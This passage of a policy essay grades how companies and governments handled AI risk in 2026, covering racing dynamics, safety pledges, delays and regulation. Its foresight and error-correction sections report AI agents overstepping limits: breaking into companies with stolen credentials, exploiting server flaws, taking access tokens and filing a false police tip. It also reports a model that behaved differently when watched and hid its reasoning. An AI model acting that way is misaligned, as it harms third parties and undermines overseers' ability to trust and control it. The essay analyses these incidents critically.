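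The demand depends first on how many organisations can build such systems. Perhaps nine companies are close enough to the frontier to matter. If they shared the permitted risk equally, each could run a risk of about 1 in 90,000 a year. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. So a capability that only the leaders have today may be available to everyone in about a year, and nobody could then withdraw it.

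Falling costs widen access further. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $10,000 of AI today would need about $770 in a year and $59 in two. Building a frontier model is far more expensive than using one, so the number of users will grow much faster than the number of builders. But if 10,000 people had a model that could help them cause a catastrophe, and nothing stopped them, each person's yearly risk of causing one could be no more than 1 in 100 million to keep the total risk to about 1 in 10,000.

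Progress has also sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If danger grows at the same rate as ability, a safety margin that used to last a year now lasts six months.

### The steward and the grading scale

The steward here consists of the companies that build the systems, the governments that could stop them, and the public, who bear the risk and elect some of those governments. Grading only one company would not be enough, because even a perfectly careful developer could lose its lead to a careless one.

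Each of the five functions gets one of three grades. "Adequate" means the observable signs are present wherever a failure could be catastrophic. "Borderline" means some companies or governments show the signs, or the signs haven't faced a serious test. "Inadequate" means the signs are missing where they matter most. The grades are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably move any grade by one step.

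Seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for sharing information was a B+. For existential safety, no company scored above a D+ and six got an F, according to the index's two-page summary.

The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so it has a view on what the answer should be. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The panel saw no evidence from after 3 June, so it missed the summer's incidents and the companies' responses to them.

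### Foreseeing harm: borderline

People in the industry have foreseen the general danger well. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. In September, Amodei made a more specific prediction, which an assessor can check in 2027. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expected that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

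The best evidence of foresight comes from cryptography. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had tested for this partly because an early discovery gives defenders time to act. They promptly told the American government, kept their methods secret, and moved their own switch to newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But if other laboratories are six to twelve months behind, they could find the same weaknesses during 2027, when much of the internet may still rely on the old cryptography.

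The companies have been much worse at foreseeing their own accidents. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then discovered that its Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests as early as April. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected it by mistake.

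Tests of dangerous behaviour are also becoming less informative. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. In government, President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

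### Weighing everyone affected: inadequate

An assessor should look for a decision that changed because people who bear the risk objected. One of the clearest changes of 2026 instead weakened a safety measure. An early version of Trump's executive order on AI safety gave the government up to 90 days to test a powerful model before its release. Trump worried that the order would cost American companies their lead over China. The version he signed in June allows up to 30 days, and only if the company volunteers, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

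About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. The heads of the main American AI companies now say much the same, but it is hard to name a model that any of them withheld because the public objected. People in other countries have even less influence. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had kept its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

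There is some evidence on the other side. In October the White House began requiring companies to notify anyone affected by a security incident involving their models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Amodei also opposes any law that would weaken people's right to sue. Notification and lawsuits help people after the harm is done, which would be too late in an existential catastrophe. Confidence in this grade is low to medium because outsiders seldom see which objections a company considered.

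### Holding back when warranted: inadequate

AI companies have given up more for safety in 2026 than in any earlier year. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June, and Amodei thinks the company lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused some training and moved teams to security work until they met set criteria, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks and later halted the launch of its successor when researchers raised concerns.

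Then on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project calculated how long a delay these steps would cause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to study the waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

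| Step | Estimated delay to dangerous AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | 126 days to superintelligence |

These figures are small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year, and only if the developers kept to it throughout. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay, but its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for that delay to gain a year.

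Anthropic can also use the six-week delay to make its next model safer. At the rate of learning Gan assumed, six weeks of safety research would reduce the later hazard by about 11 per cent. That would be worthwhile, but if the researcher who resigned is right, the hazard has to fall more than a hundredfold.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company alone knew the original date and alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

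The companies have moved backwards on naming a stopping condition in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. OpenAI changed its rules in 2025 so that it may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how close the danger is, which nobody knows, though the industry has at least admitted that it can't see clearly.

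### Acting together: inadequate

The main American agreement is a White House accord that six companies signed in September. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a committee of each board review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, though Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators are not getting all of that access.

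None of this binds a company that changes its mind. Congress could change that, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals. None has passed, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require its approval before any advanced model's release. The politics have shifted quickly. In September the FRONTIER Act was part of a package that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), while none of the three proposals in December would override stronger state laws.

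American companies may not even be free to agree among themselves to slow down. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google after the heads of those companies publicly supported slowing down. The suit alleges an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for an antitrust waiver. The courts have not decided whether the suit has merit, but a company's lawyers now have a reason to advise against joint restraint, which would help most.

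Cooperation between countries is weaker still. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold China back. China is working on a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, but nobody yet knows what it could require of its members.

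The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains why a treaty would be hard to enforce. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not detect those from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI looks like one answering users' questions. The article also describes a mathematical model of a race between two powers. In the case closest to Amodei's plan, the leader pauses and the other side sprints to catch up. The follower's growing fear of catastrophe ends the sprint in the model, not a shortage of chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of AI accidents with Beijing might do more to end such a sprint than export controls, though it would not solve the problem of detection.

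### Noticing and correcting error: borderline

The companies' record is strongest here. Anthropic began to review its security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all of them the same day when it found signs of trouble. A first review of 141,000 test runs found three incidents. The company later scanned 481 million transcripts and found a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company built to detect attempts to escape a test, block them and alert a person.

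In October Anthropic published a further report of less serious behaviour, which Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes. One model met an error in a university's online tool, found a security flaw in the server, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Another took access tokens from a local government's property map and queried the server directly. A third filled in a police form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, without trying to do harm. In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

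The companies have sometimes found their faults slowly, or after outsiders did. Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. The police, who had already marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed the break-ins in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

The same kind of mistake also kept happening. One outside partner had built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, and Meta's AI broke into another company in August because an outside firm had set up a test incorrectly.

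Anthropic listed many incidents partly because it searched hundreds of millions of records, so the length of the list alone should not count against the company.

### The grades together

| Function | Grade | Confidence | Best evidence for a higher grade | Best evidence for a lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing harm | Borderline | Medium | Two companies looked for and found weaknesses in cryptography before releasing the models | Testers could not tell whether Astra was safe |
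| Weighing everyone affected | Inadequate | Low to medium | Companies must now notify victims of incidents | The White House cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 |
| Holding back when warranted | Inadequate | Medium | Anthropic and OpenAI delayed valuable models | The training delay buys two to three days |
| Acting together | Inadequate | High | Six companies accepted deadlines for outside audits | No binding law or treaty limits how capable AI may become |
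| Noticing and correcting error | Borderline | Medium | Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and published what it found | It took 72 days to find the false police tip |

### What depends on the pass mark

The methods for setting a pass mark give different answers about individual companies.

| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk target | Not shown to pass | No company can demonstrate a yearly risk below 1 in 90,000 |
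| Expert panel, average of C or better | Three companies pass | Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, where C is 2.0 |
| Expert panel, C or better in every domain | No company passes | Nobody got above D+ for existential safety |
| Yudkowsky's checklist | Fail | It requires a two-year lead, and the leaders are months apart |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Fail | Most Americans think AI is already moving too fast |
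| Enough wisdom to keep improving | Unclear | Companies correct mistakes faster than before, but the technology is also advancing faster |

The three leading companies pass if good information-sharing can make up for poor preparation against extinction, and fail otherwise. Google DeepMind passes on the average by a hundredth of a point. A more lenient risk target would not change the first row. Accepting a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe over the decade would allow each company a risk of about 1 in 9,000 a year, and nobody could demonstrate that a company's risk was that low either.

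Companies, governments and the public have not shown that together they could safely handle AI that far outperforms people. This conclusion holds under every method except the lenient average and possibly the last. The grade for acting together is the most secure, because even someone who trusts each American company has to explain what would restrain the others. The methods settle much less about the models already in use. A regulator could let people keep using today's AI and still refuse permission to train something much more powerful.

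### Two readings of the same year

Someone who thinks present stewardship is adequate can argue that developers and the government are learning about as fast as anyone could reasonably expect. AI agents broke into companies and government websites, but the damage has been small so far. Developers found most of the cases themselves, told the victims and changed their methods. Fierce rivals reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government and kept the methods secret. In June the White House asked only for voluntary tests, and by December it had set dates for outside audits. On this view AI is more like aviation than like the first atomic bomb, because it fails in small ways that people can learn from. Someone who holds this view can also argue that a long pause would postpone new medicines and might give the lead to a country that cares less about safety.

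Critics reply that people are learning more slowly than the danger is growing. The incidents continued through the summer despite each company's repairs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is expanding but not keeping pace with deployment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes voluntary commitments eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would have to agree to slow down. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

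The optimistic reading is reasonable for systems like today's, whose failures people have survived and studied. It is weak for the systems the companies are trying to build, because it assumes that small failures will continue to happen before large ones and that developers will still be able to recognise them. Astra's behaviour in tests is already a reason to doubt the second assumption.

Some evidence will come by the end of January, when the six signatories should have auditors and minimum controls in place and Anthropic will have to decide whether its next model is safe enough to train. If an auditor forced a company to stop, that would raise the grade for acting together much more than another essay in favour of slowing down.
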